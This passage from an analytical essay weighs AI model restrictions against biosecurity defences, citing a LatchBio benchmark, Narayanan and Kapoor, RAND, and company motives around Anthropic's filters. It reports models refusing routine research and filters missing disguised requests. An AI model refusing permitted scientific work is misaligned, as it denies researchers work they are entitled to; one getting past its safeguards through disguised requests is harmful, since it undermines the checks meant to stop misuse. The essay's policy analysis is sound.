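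A dollar is far too little for some users. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year and the filter delays it by one month, about 830 people die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody will identify them, so their deaths are easier to ignore than deaths from an attack. But the filter delays the drug only by as much as using the weaker model instead of Fable 5 slows the work, and Anthropic gives some verified life scientists fuller access.

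The initial restriction was defensible as a temporary measure, because Anthropic could reverse it and did. A permanent one would be much harder to justify, because many of the blocked questions turned out not to need blocking. Anthropic's post gives no estimate of how much research the filter delayed or how many dangerous requests it stopped, so outsiders can't check whether its benefits justified the delays.

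Filters also miss dangerous requests and block harmless ones. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the biology software company LatchBio, tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them. Many failed to recognise concealed threats, yet models also refused a significant share of routine research. LatchBio attributes some of these errors to filters that react to the wording of a request. They may block a harmless task that contains an alarming word and miss a hazard in a protein structure file. Because attackers can disguise their requests, such filters may inconvenience honest scientists more than competent attackers.

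### Defences or restrictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should rely mainly on strengthening its defences, not on restricting models. A model usually lacks the context to recognise misuse, such as whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look at who sent the email and to how many people. They also regard restrictions as fragile, because a single capable model without them would defeat the policy, and they worry that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies. Better defences are useful even if the fears about AI are exaggerated, because DNA screening and disease surveillance also help against attackers who use no AI, and surveillance helps against natural epidemics.

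The short lag of open-weight models and the evidence that filters miss disguised requests both support their argument. Restrictions can also leave governments knowing less about the danger. NTI notes that limiting access to biological models may make it harder for outsiders to see what those models can do.

The reply is that some attacks could spread faster than any defence. If infections double every five days and ten people are infected at the start, about ten million will be infected after 100 days unless people change their behaviour. Several governments have set 100 days as a target for developing a vaccine against a new disease. The first authorisation of a widely tested COVID-19 vaccine came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Masks and ventilation can help sooner because they work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones, but only if governments have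 bought enough in advance.

This reply is much weaker for other attacks. Software makers can repair a flaw before an attacker uses it, and antibiotics can protect people exposed to anthrax if they receive them in time. The case for restricting models is therefore strongest where they could help with new contagious pathogens, and it doesn't automatically extend to everything called a WMD risk.

RAND's plan for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks combines the two approaches. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Owens describes nine measures, including controlling access to sensitive biological data, making weapons materials harder to get, and detecting misuse early. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attacker has less reason to release a disease that a country could quickly contain. Steph Guerra, the lead author, acknowledges that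 biology has benefited from open data and proposes tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the most dangerous datasets.

Restrictions can delay a danger by months, but many defences take years to build. Restrictions are therefore most useful when people use the delay to work on defences, as software makers did when Anthropic gave them early access to Mythos Preview. Spending on defence should come first, and restrictions should be reserved for the few abilities that could let an attack spread faster than any response.

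### What claimants have to gain

Companies can profit from alarm. When a company warns that its model is dangerously capable, it also advertises the model's capability. Strict rules may also burden small rivals more than a company that can afford a large safety team. A rule that requires filters would be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, because users can remove the filters.

Companies can also profit from reassuring people about risks. Customers prefer products that seem safe, and legislators have less reason to regulate an industry that seems to have its risks under control. When Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that scientists had sought its models' help with potentially dangerous biology, it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, WDBO reported. The planned sale could have given it a reason to publicize the risk or to play it down, since investors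 might have liked the evidence that it monitored misuse or might have worried about lawsuits.

Critics and researchers have interests too. Mozilla, which publishes estimates of how well open models perform, campaigns for open-source software. The company that disputed Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview sells a competing product. Biosecurity researchers may find it easier to win grants when people fear epidemics, and biologists' careers depend on access to data. Nearly everyone making these claims has something to gain, so that alone is not enough to reject a claim.

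A person's motive affects how much their word should count. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that its developer would announce a danger 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The announcement should raise our estimate only to about 27%. The developer's motive does not affect the result of a test run by an independent laboratory. If that test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a flag alone should raise our estimate from 20% to about 69%.

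Some statements by interested parties deserve more weight because they embarrass the party making them. Anthropic's account of the filter gap is an example, since Mowshowitz says the company revealed much that it did not have to. This evidence is still imperfect, because a reputation for honesty is good for business and a company can choose which failures to disclose.

It helps to compare AI companies' warnings with the views of people who don't sell AI models. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). This makes it unlikely that the companies invented the concern for publicity. But the survey is weak evidence of how large the risk is, because "meaningfully" is vague and many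 of the experts may have based their views on the companies' own reports.

The best response to a suspicious motive is to check the claim. For its August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and used it to review the section on misaligned AI. The review included a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest and a criticism that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", The Next Web reported. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Still, a company's own product is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of these reports, but had not requested one for the August report.
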